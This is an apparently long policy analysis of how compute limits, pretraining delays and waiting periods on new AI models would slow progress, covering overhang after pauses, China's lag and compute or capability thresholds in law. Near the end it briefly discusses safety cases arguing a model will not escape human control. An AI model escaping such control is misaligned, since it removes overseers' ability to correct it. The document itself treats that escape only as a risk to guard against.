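
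The middle formula can also be applied to holding back only part of research compute, although Whitfill and colleagues don't use it that way. If only training compute stops growing, 49 per cent of the growth rate remains (0.95/1.95), close to the 41 to 53 per cent from the earlier static calculation. If only experimental compute stops growing, 51 per cent remains. If both stop growing, progress eventually slows to zero, because ideas keep getting harder to find and the model has no other input to make up for it.

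### Do real models fit the formula?

If the power law is right, a logarithmic plot of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line for any family of models that share the same methods, with the same slope for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They had direct but somewhat hasty measurements of time horizons for the Llama models and estimated the rest from benchmark scores.

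Whitfill and colleagues let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level but required all of them to share one slope. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted, possibly because all the Llama models were trained on the same text, so the bigger ones had less data for their size. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 94.9%.

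This is fairly good agreement over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but Whitfill and colleagues don't call it decisive, since it comes from only two families. The comparison also tests only the step from effective compute to time horizon, so it doesn't support the more controversial assumption that only experiments improve algorithms.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On these figures, AI reaches a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-month task in 2033 rather than 2029, as the old trend implies. At 80 per cent reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. If returns to compute also diminish, as they may have for the largest Llama and Qwen models, the delay for one-week tasks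 at 50 per cent reliability grows from two years to seven.

Several of these inputs are now out of date. The 2029 date is based on time horizons doubling about every seven months, but Ho and colleagues later estimated a doubling time of around five months. If that faster trend continued, models would reach one-month tasks in about 2028. OpenAI's spending projections are from September 2025, which is also old for this industry. Whitfill and colleagues published a web tool that lets anyone enter a newer compute projection, which fixes the outdated spending projections but not the outdated doubling time.

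METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is a bigger challenge to Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which that can happen only if research compute starts growing twice as fast. Anthropic's experimental compute might have done so, but METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI assistance. Whitfill and colleagues had warned that their model would stop working once AI labour could drive progress by itself, and it may already be less accurate for that reason.

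### A tenfold cut in all research compute

The other estimates come from the AI Futures Model, which does include AI labour. AI Futures Project built it to predict when AI will reach certain milestones, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) introduced an upgraded version. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work) until 2040. Lifland says companies should pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time for an international deal.

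One adaptation of the model simulates a developer that suddenly loses 90 per cent of its research compute and spreads the cut evenly across experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. In the median result, its progress is about six times slower than that of a developer whose compute and staff stop growing on the same day, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown would be larger compared with a developer that keeps buying chips.

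The standard version of the model multiplies all the training compute a company has ever used by its current algorithmic efficiency. This gives unrealistic results when compute falls suddenly. If the modeller divides the total by ten, the company's best system immediately becomes much less capable in the model, even though the company still has the weights. If the modeller leaves the total unchanged, the model applies every new algorithm to training that finished years ago, and the cut appears to slow progress by at most half.

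The adapted version avoids both errors by treating training compute as a flow, an amount used per year. Suppose a company has trained with 100 units of compute at an efficiency of 1, and efficiency then doubles. In the standard version, its effective compute jumps from 100 to 200 without any new training. In the adapted version, it stays at 100, and each new unit of compute adds 2. A company using 10 units a year therefore gains 20 a year, while one using 1 unit gains 2.

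Write X for effective compute built up so far and T for the training compute used per year. The growth rate of X, which measures the pace of progress, is

g = A × T / X

A tenfold cut in T makes g ten times smaller at first. But algorithms keep improving, so each new unit of training yields more and g partly recovers, levelling off when X and A grow at the same rate.

How far it recovers depends on two quantities. One is r, the factor by which research effort falls, and the other is b, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The following algebra is a reconstruction from the model's assumptions. If progress ends up N times slower, the equation for g implies that the smaller company needs algorithms 10/N times better than the larger one's to reach the same capability. Having used up more of the easy ideas, it finds further ones (10/N)^b times harder. The slowdown is therefore

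N = r × (10/N)^b, which gives N = (r × 10^b)^(1/(1 + b))

If r is 4 and b is 1, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. This is consistent, because the smaller company's algorithms have to be 10/6.3, or 1.58, times better, and 4 × 1.58 is 6.3. The formula also gives the right results at the extremes described for the original model, since N approaches 10 if ideas get harder extremely fast and equals r if they barely get harder. The values 4 and 1 are illustrative, but they show how a sixfold slowdown can arise.

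With the same values, halving compute would slow progress by a factor of about 1.7. The slowdown is smaller than the cut in both cases because research effort falls by less than compute does.

In the simulations, the median drops to about five if the cut comes two years before AI can fully automate coding. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. The model also relies on a poll of AI researchers about how much their work depends on experimental compute. The real slowdown from a tenfold cut could be somewhat larger than the estimate, because the model represents training as one endless run. Some improvements require a new base model, and training one from scratch on a tenth of the chips would take ten times as long.

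How much a cut in compute slows progress depends on whether compute keeps growing afterward. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American developers could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than one might expect, because each step up in capability requires multiplying the compute used before. That is reasonable for a one-time cut. If compute triples every year, a company that gives up half of it falls about seven and a half months behind its old path, then progresses at its old speed. If its compute also stops growing, it falls further behind every year.

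### Why a short wait can cost more than a longer delay

On 1 December 2026, the day after Amodei's second pacing essay, Lifland published the group's estimates for Amodei's proposals. He used two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can fully automate AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

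A 14-day waiting period throughout the approach to these milestones would delay the first by a median of about two weeks and the second by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. The six-week pretraining delay sets progress back by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

In the model, Anthropic's 42-day pretraining delay sets the company back less than the 14-day delay, because it affects one run and most other research continues. When the run starts in January, the company can use whatever better methods and data it has found in the meantime. Its estimated loss is therefore only 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks.

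The waiting period applies to every new model. By the formula in the last section, a single 14-day wait delays progress by about 1.3 days if the new model speeds up research by a tenth. A single wait or a single pretraining delay therefore slows progress by no more than a few days. Lifland's estimates differ mostly because they compare one pretraining delay with a long series of waits. Ten six-week pretraining delays would slow progress by about three or four weeks, if their effects simply added up.

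Repeated waits also slow progress more as AI contributes more to research. Suppose the pace of progress doubles every six months because each model is a better researcher than the last. A company that always uses 60-day-old models then works at about 80 per cent of the pace it could have reached, and one using 14-day-old models at about 95 per cent. Over a year, the first company loses roughly ten weeks of progress and the second just under three. This estimate is much cruder than Lifland's simulation, but the results are similar in size.

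Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

Amodei wrote in his first essay that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not delay superintelligence by that much. In their results, each day of waiting delays it by about 2.6 days for the short wait and 2.1 days for the long one. At the lower rate, a one-year delay would need a wait of nearly six months, and probably longer, since the effect of each extra day seems to shrink.

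| Measure | What continues | Estimated effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the usual growth in all research compute | Research on a more slowly growing stock of chips | Time horizons grow half as fast | Whitfill and colleagues |
| Tenfold cut in all research compute, with no growth afterwards | The same mix of work on a tenth of the chips | About 6 times slower than a freeze without a cut | Adapted AI Futures Model |
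| One six-week pretraining delay | Other research | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Research with older models | About 2 and 4 weeks at the two milestones | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Research with older models | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Research with older models | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

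Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, since six weeks could be long enough for a rival to release a better product even if the delay hardly changes when AI takes over the research.

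### Where do the freed chips and staff go?

The estimate of two or three days assumes that research continues. If a company stopped all its research for six weeks, it would lose the full 42 days. The effect of a pretraining pause therefore depends mainly on what the company does with the resources it would have used for the run.

By the earlier estimate, moving the chips to experiments would allow only about a ninth more experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, this eventually makes algorithms about 10 per cent more efficient than they would otherwise be. At their estimate of 3.5-fold progress a year, this one-time gain equals roughly one month of algorithmic progress.

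The freed chips may be more useful in reinforcement learning, as long as the developer has enough good training tasks. The developer could also run more automated researchers, but they would need chips for their experiments. Each of these uses helps until another input runs short, so the freed resources make up for only part of the lost progress.

Staff can move between dimensions too. A pretraining researcher can look for better ways to filter data, or design smaller experiments whose results will improve the next run. In that case the pause delays some progress but does not waste the researcher's time. Anthropic instead moved many of its technical staff to safety and security work. If their former teams slowed down as a result, the company lost more capability progress than it would have from the pretraining delay alone. It could recover some of that progress, since better monitoring and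 fewer security failures also make research run more smoothly.

If a developer rents fewer chips during a pause, the cloud provider can rent them to a competitor, which then speeds up while the developer slows down. The model estimates in the table are for a leading developer, so they give little indication of how much the whole industry would slow in that case.

A limit can also apply to how companies use their compute. In August 2026 AI Futures Project proposed, as one option, that companies use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, which would leave 5 per cent for everything else, including work on capabilities. In 2024 research accounted for about 74 per cent of OpenAI's total compute spending. A company with that split would have to cut its research compute to about a fifteenth, ignoring any safety research that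 counted towards the 25 per cent.

Under the reconstructed formula with the same example values, a fifteenfold cut in research compute would make progress eight to nine times slower if compute then stopped growing. But a limit on shares would not stop total compute from growing, because serving customers brings in money for more chips. A twentieth of a larger total is more research compute. If total compute tripled every year, research compute would return to its old level in about two and a half years. The group suggests measuring capabilities and adjusting the shares over time, which could prevent this recovery.

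### Can labour replace the missing compute?

Whitfill and colleagues tested their assumption about labour by adding labour to their model. They gave it about two-thirds of the weight in research and experimental compute one-third, following an estimate for OpenAI. Halving compute growth then reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the original model. The difference is small partly because OpenAI's staff was growing only 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its compute.

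AI labour can grow much faster than that. If research compute triples every year, the same formula gives a loss of 41 per cent when labour grows 1.6-fold and 29 per cent when it grows fivefold. The fivefold figure is only an illustration, but results from before AI did much research may therefore overstate the effect of a compute slowdown today.

The equation treats labour as a separate input, but AI systems that do research need chips to run. A company with a fixed amount of research compute can run more of these systems only by making them more efficient or by taking chips away from experiments and training. A limit on all research compute therefore leaves less room for substitution than a limit on training runs alone.

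In the adapted AI Futures Model, the amount of research done while AI is taking over the work depends mostly on experimental compute, and losing AI labour matters less and less. This assumption has a large effect on the result. The last section gave Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how easily labour replaces compute, 2.6 and close to 0. If experimental and training compute fall tenfold while labour stays the same, and labour and experimental compute have equal weight, research effort falls by a factor of 2.2 under the first estimate and nearly 10 under the second. With these values in the reconstructed formula, and b still at 1, progress is either 4.7 or nearly 10 times slower.

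The slowdown is large even in the first case because better algorithms can't improve a model without training compute. A large number of brilliant AI researchers might discover a much better training method, but a company with a tenth of its former chips would be slow to benefit from it. This seems to be the strongest reason to expect a deep cut in all research compute to slow progress a lot, whatever turns out to be true about labour.

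### How wrong could the estimates be?

The AI Futures Model has a poor recent record of predicting how much AI speeds up AI progress, the quantity that matters most here. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated from METR's report that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up at least that large by November 2026.

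They responded by bringing their dates forward, and all six authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Their methods still give different dates. When they keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate for November, the median date is February 2027. When they extend the trend in the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report, the date is mid-2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of reaching the milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

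An estimate of delay can still be right even if the predicted arrival date is wrong. Lifland's figures come from comparing simulated progress with and without a waiting period, so an error that moves both dates by six months doesn't change the difference between them. An error about how quickly progress accelerates matters more. Using 60-day-old models slows research by 37 per cent if the pace doubles every three months, but only 11 per cent if it doubles once a year.

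A single assumption about research judgement can greatly change that acceleration. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures Model that divides this judgement into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results will hold at large scale, which AI can practise because later experiments provide feedback. The other is knowing whether a better test score means a better product or a real scientific advance, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at both equally fast, the model predicts that it will automate nearly all white-collar work in June 2027. If it improves at the second skill only a sixth as fast, the predicted date moves to February 2029.

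That difference of 20 months is about five times the delay Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait. The usefulness of waiting periods also depends on how quickly models improve at the judgement that limits research. Keeping new models away from research for two months delays progress only a little if they are slightly better than old ones at this judgement, but much more if models are improving quickly in both skills.

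The estimates for waiting periods, the pretraining delay and the tenfold cut also depend on closely related versions of one model. Gould and Bostock's work shows that other people can get similar results from the model, but their results would share any mistake in its structure. The results fit the views of the group that built the model, since they make Anthropic's voluntary steps look small and compute cuts look powerful. The reasons behind that ranking are sound enough to make it believable, but the exact number of days or weeks deserves much less confidence, particularly for the pretraining delay, whose effect depends on how Anthropic uses its chips and staff until January.

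## Does held-back progress return when a pause ends?

Some held-back progress returns when a pause ends, and the most returns after a pause on pretraining alone. If a developer trained no new base models for a year but continued its other research, its first pretraining run afterwards could plausibly recover about 70 per cent of the growth it had missed. It would recover much less if investors had stopped paying for chips in the meantime. Rivals that kept working would gain ground, though Chinese developers might gain less than expected because they depend partly on new American models.

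### What piles up

An "overhang" is capability that developers could gain quickly if they were allowed to. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, written when GPT-4 was the reference model, suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the current AI boom as the release of an earlier overhang. Before ChatGPT, factories made close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of text were available digitally. Since the start of 2022, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold.

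During a pause on pretraining, builders would keep finishing data centres that developers had already ordered. Developers can use the new chips to serve customers and move them to a training run later. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, adds that energy supply and talent may also keep growing while AI progress stalls, since these trends span many industries.

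Researchers would keep testing network designs and text filters in small models, but the best designs and filters would go unused until the next base model is trained. Fewer training environments would go unused, because developers would apply most of them to existing models right away, leaving only tasks that are still too hard for those models. Developers would also use most new scaffolding immediately, but some designs need a stronger model, as Anthropic found with its software for managing several workspaces.

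A limit on new chips would leave much less progress to return when it ended, because developers would keep training on the chips they had and use each better method in the next run. A pause on experiments would let chips accumulate if construction continued, but when it ended, researchers would have untested ideas and need months to find out which ones worked.

China already has a small overhang of chips. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, the Chinese government has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 to help domestic chipmakers, and many of these chips are said to be in Hong Kong. If the government allowed the imports, Chinese developers could start using the chips without waiting for a factory to make more.

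### When does a pause end in a burst?

AI Impacts argues that a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if developers can recover most of the progress they missed and either the restriction ends suddenly or they find a way around it.

A restriction could end suddenly because it expires on a set date, a court strikes it down, or a rival country's progress alarms the government that imposed it. A company can end its own pause at any time. A ceiling on training compute that rises in small steps would release the overhang gradually. If a restriction lasts and nobody can evade it, the overhang makes no difference.

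On the second condition, AI Impacts compares two extremes. In one, developers return to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they merely resume at their old speed, so a pause of six months sets them back by six months for good. If f is the share of the missed growth that returns, then

lasting delay = (1 − f) × length of the pause

AI Impacts expects the truth to lie between the extremes but does not say where. The growth rates from earlier sections allow a rough estimate for a one-year stop on new base models. Without the stop, training compute would have grown fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute would have grown 15-fold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If the first run after the stop uses the same share of the chips as before and benefits from the full threefold gain in algorithmic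 efficiency, effective compute rises 2.2 × 3, or 6.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that recovers 70 per cent of the missed growth and leaves the developer between three and four months behind where it would have been without the stop.

The developer could catch up completely by giving the run 2.3 times its usual share of the chips. But the estimate also assumes that researchers find better methods just as fast without large runs to test them in, which Gundlach and colleagues' work on scale gives reason to doubt. AI Impacts similarly argues that a run of 10^28 operations would go better if the developer had gained experience from one of 10^27 a year earlier, though nobody knows how much better.

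Long lead times make it harder to catch up after a pause by adding chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, a developer can rent a small number of chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years, a very large one two to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Overall, each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year. A developer can therefore quickly use chips that it ordered before or during the pause, but if it ordered none, it will have to wait for them after the restriction is lifted. Epoch AI concedes that lead times can shrink, since xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

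The two conditions apply differently to each dimension.

| Dimension paused | Can the pause end suddenly? | How much lost ground returns? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes, but the next run takes weeks or months | Much of it, if chips and methods have piled up |
| Post-training | Yes, if secure computers are ready | Some; new environments wait, but unused chip time is gone |
| Inference compute | Yes, as soon as someone lifts the cap | Users regain long answers at once; developers lack the training data they would have produced |
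| Scaffolding | Hardly applies, because outsiders keep working | Little is lost |
| Self-improvement | Yes, when a waiting period expires | Little; the new model starts helping, but the research it would have done is missing |

Research takes the longest to recover, because extra chips can't shorten a series of experiments that each depend on the results of the one before. Waiting periods therefore leave little overhang (held-back progress that returns quickly once a pause ends), and most of the modest delay they cause should last.

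### Does scarcity lead to better methods?

The estimate so far assumes that efficiency improves at its usual rate during a pause, but it might improve faster. Researchers who would otherwise look for ways to use twice as many chips next year would have to look for methods that need less compute. If some of those methods also work at larger scale, the developer could come out of the pause ahead of where it would have been.

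Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds some merit in the argument that scarce compute speeds up innovation. Developers with few chips have a stronger reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, and a failed idea wastes less compute because their training runs are smaller. DeepSeek, for example, invented the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO and a way for models to use less memory. Epoch AI still doubts that scarcity speeds up innovation overall, because experiments need compute and companies with plenty of it produced the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

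AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a more extreme case. In its model, a developer's research staff grows a thousandfold by adding AI systems, each as good as the best human researcher, while compute stays fixed. Progress becomes only 25 times faster. This suggests that extra researchers can still speed up progress greatly without more chips, but that the gain from moving human staff to efficiency work would be much less than proportional to the number of people moved.

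AI Impacts asks why developers would not already be looking for these improvements, since cheaper training is always valuable. The best answer is that they do look, but mostly for small, reliable gains that fit the next big run. In the one-year example, a developer that gave its first run the usual share of chips would need efficiency to grow nearly sevenfold, instead of threefold, to match its old path. If it could go straight to a run five times as large, any extra efficiency would put it ahead of that path.

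The argument is most plausible for a pause on pretraining alone, because researchers would still have compute for experiments. If a pause cut all research compute, they would have more reason to seek efficiency but less ability to test their ideas.

### Would the investment continue?

The other assumption is that someone keeps paying for chips. AI Impacts lists several ways in which AI progress leads to more progress. Better models bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, and collect useful data from their users. A pause weakens all of these effects, so AI Impacts considers a full catch-up even less realistic than the technical obstacles alone would suggest.

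Some people fear, or hope, that a pause would end the investment boom. Investors have been paying for data centres years before earning a return. Epoch AI expects them to wait for returns before each new step. If they do, a long pause on new models would leave them with few results to judge by. If they cancelled orders, chipmakers would put off new factories. Restarting could then take the four to five years a new factory requires, and the pause would be very hard to reverse.

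Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, an asset manager's commentary on Amodei's first pacing essay, attributes growing demand for compute mainly to better models and wider adoption. A slowdown would threaten the first, but Invesco expects only a short-lived effect on the AI boom, because existing models would keep getting cheaper and more people would use them. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) also says adoption has a lot of room to grow. It cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis in which generative AI accounted for 5.7 per cent of working hours by August 2025, and a Stanford report in which the use of AI agents was still below 10 per cent in almost every business function.

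Both articles support the view that a pause of a few months would not end the boom. They are less convincing about a pause of several years, because adoption alone would have to justify a build-out that investors had based partly on future models. In the one-year example, if the stock of chips did not grow, the first run after the pause would recover only about 41 per cent of the missed growth, and the lasting delay would be about seven months.

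The risk is greater for a company that pauses alone. Every week it holds back, rivals can release a better model and win its customers, investors and researchers, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out. Small Chinese developers are the most exposed. Mint reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money. A developer that runs out of money during a pause cannot recover the progress it held back, though its staff may take some of its methods elsewhere.

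### Developers who do not pause

Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. "Months behind" normally means how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which depends on what both do next.

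The first figure is close to Epoch AI's average gap of seven months, which ranges from four to 14. ChinaTalk takes the second figure from IFP. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates, based partly on experiments with DeepSeek's R1, that Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

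The growth rates used earlier give a similar result. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 16-fold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of just over 12 months. Distillation would have to match the effect of a fourfold increase in compute to win back half of that lead. That fits Epoch AI's tentative guess that distillation can shrink a tenfold gap by a factor of several but not close it.

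In ChinaTalk's view, followers gain more than IFP's figure suggests. They can also buy training environments and datasets for much less a few months after the leader did. However, ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead to account for models not yet released.

A slower leader gives followers less to copy. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares the followers to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ByteDance's founder seems to agree. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he banned his AI team from distilling other companies' models, saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to pull ahead.

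If American developers stopped completely and Chinese developers kept increasing their compute at the present rate, the Chinese developers might nearly catch up after about seven months by copying what already exists. They would then have to rely on their own work, and by ChinaTalk's figures they would not pass the American level until 13 or 14 months after the stop. If American developers only slowed down, their lead would shrink more gradually. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

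This conclusion depends on the estimate of how much copying helps. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) accepts that training on a stronger model's answers helps but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to changes in the model's architecture. If Beren and Moonshot are right, Chinese developers could pass a stopped leader in much less than 13 months.

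New American restrictions may help show whether held-back progress returns. Anthropic says its defences have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, and since 19 November a US rule has restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in certain overseas data centres. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that the defences against distillation would affect post-training first, while the chip rule would have a major effect on large pretraining runs. Zhipu's next flagship model is already late. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing.

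If updates to existing Chinese models slow before the chip shortage has much effect, that will support ChinaTalk's view of copying. Programming will be the hardest area to judge, because customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes even when its reasoning is hidden. For the same reason, followers can keep pace most easily in programming, which is also the area that matters most for self-improvement.

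None of this protects an American company that pauses alone from its American rivals, which could overtake it within months without copying anything.

Open-weight models also limit what a pause can hold back, because outsiders can keep improving them. NDTV reports that AISI, testing only hacking tasks, found the best Chinese open models four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Mozilla's estimate of three to six months in September and says the new restrictions could widen the gap to nine. With any of these gaps, a one-year pause on closed models alone would give open models time to come close to the paused frontier, though their developers would have fewer new models to learn from.

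A shrinking lead over China could also end a pause abruptly. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Without an agreed figure, one impressive Chinese release might persuade the government to lift a restriction. If that happened a year into a pause, American developers would have a year's worth of new chips and untried methods ready to use.

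## Which rules would reach which dimension?

Rules based on training compute reach pretraining and, if legislators write them broadly, post-training. A limit on all of a developer's research compute also reaches most self-improvement. No proposal reaches scaffolding well. The measure OpenAI suggests for a common ceiling would miss most progress outside pretraining. A developer that crosses a compute threshold in current law takes on new duties but may keep training.

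### Thresholds that are already law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers above it must publish information about each new model they release and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

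The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, which would put it above both thresholds. At the prices in that example, reaching the European threshold would cost about $17 million and reaching the Californian one about $170 million, so most small developers stay below both.

Both laws count compute beyond pretraining. California includes compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an existing model. The preamble to the European law mentions fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data before release. Heavy post-training can therefore push a model over either threshold. Neither law counts the compute used to answer customers or improvements to the software around the model. However, the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

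A compute threshold is useful mainly because a developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it. LawAI (2025), a legal research institute, told California's advisers that such thresholds make an excellent first filter but work best alongside tests of what a model can do. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued in 2024 that safety rules without a threshold would punish startups and entrench the largest companies. Courts and regulators might use training compute as a rough guide to a system's risk even where no statute sets a threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024).

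Anthropic has proposed narrower criteria for US law. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wants to review these criteria every year and eventually replace the compute test with a capability test, because better methods will let developers build dangerous models with less compute.

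### Limits on all research compute

A cap on each training run would hold back pretraining, but final runs take only about a tenth of research compute. felipecalerof therefore proposes a hard cap on a developer's total research compute and, below that cap, a tax that rises with the amount the developer uses. A limit on individual training runs would serve as a backstop in case a company evades both.

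A cap fixes the quantity of compute, so it is better than a tax if harm jumps sharply at some level of capability, as it might with a model that humans cannot control. If harm grows smoothly, a tax lets the most valuable research continue and makes the rest too expensive. As an invented example, suppose the tax is 20 per cent on a developer's first block of compute and 200 per cent on its last. A set of experiments that costs $100 million before tax would cost $120 million in the first block and $300 million in the last, so the developer would probably drop the least promising experiments.

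A tax also weakens over time, because companies can afford to pay more for the same research as AI earns more. This relieves some of the pressure that builds up behind a fixed cap, but it also lets progress speed up again. Regulators could raise the tax to keep the slowdown steady, just as they could raise a cap in small steps.

AI Futures Project's proposed rule, described earlier, would set shares of compute instead of fixed amounts. Companies would use at least 70 per cent of their compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, and auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the split. Each company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share, so it would gain little by hiding capability research there, where rivals could read it. Auditors would therefore not have to decide whether each project counted as safety research.

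Both approaches would reach pretraining, post-training and the developer's own use of AI systems as researchers, because all three run on research compute. Neither would limit the inference compute that customers buy or the scaffolding that outsiders write, and the share rule could increase both. In 2024 OpenAI used about 26 per cent of its compute to serve users. Raising that to 70 per cent would nearly triple the share, and existing users could get lower prices or longer answers, though they would wait longer for better models.

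Small developers would need an exemption from the share rule. A startup that has not released a product has no customers to serve, so it could not train its first model and meet a 70 per cent minimum. Felipecalerof's cap would not affect startups if regulators set it at the level of the largest companies, but a tax that began with the first chip would. He also doubts that companies should trade allowances as they do for carbon emissions, because the same amount of compute poses more risk at the frontier than in a startup, while a tonne of carbon does the same harm whoever emits it.

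Some broader measures would affect dimensions that their supporters may not intend to affect. A ban on new data centres would restrict training, research and ordinary use, including for specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A flat tax on tokens would make answers more expensive for every user, even when the model wasn't dangerous. It would slow development of the most capable models only indirectly, by reducing the income that pays for research. Felipecalerof would tax the use of only the more capable models, but for a different purpose, to slow job losses.

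### Thresholds on what a model can do

The fifth principle in Amodei's November essay is to pace the frontier by law. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he considers either limiting the compute that companies use to advance capabilities or stopping them from training or deploying models that reach a given capability level without adequate safety measures. He prefers the second. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency would set the thresholds, that the essay gives no values for them, and that the law would not apply to smaller companies.

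In principle, a threshold based on test results is the only instrument that covers progress in every dimension, because any improvement in the results counts, whatever caused it. In practice, the results depend heavily on how the model is tested. The two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games could push a model over a threshold with no change to its weights. An agency would need to test models with good scaffolding and large token budgets, and repeat the tests as scaffolding improved and budgets grew.

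The agency could then act only against the company. It might block further training. Under another of Amodei's principles, described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it could also stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. If outsiders wrote scaffolding that took an open-weight model over the threshold after its release, the agency would have nothing left to block.

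A developer would pass such a threshold by showing that its safeguards were good enough. It could do this with a "safety case", a structured argument that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If independent auditors found the argument unconvincing, the developer would have to stop until it had dealt with their objections. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes relying on this method at present.

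The first objection is that a company can create danger without releasing a dangerous model. If its security is poor, thieves could steal its algorithms or an unreleased model. Waiting for a dangerous model could also leave too little time to stop and for other countries to agree to do the same. A company that slows down now shows other companies that it is serious.

Westover also argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while companies pressed them for approval. Companies would probably continue as before, but with official approval. Auditors might also treat similar companies differently, and some might stop useful work for too long.

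Amodei's version partly answers the first objection, because companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, well before release. It does not answer the second, because the threshold has no number attached and an agency would have to enforce it by judging arguments that no one knows how to judge. The threshold could turn out to be very strict or almost meaningless.

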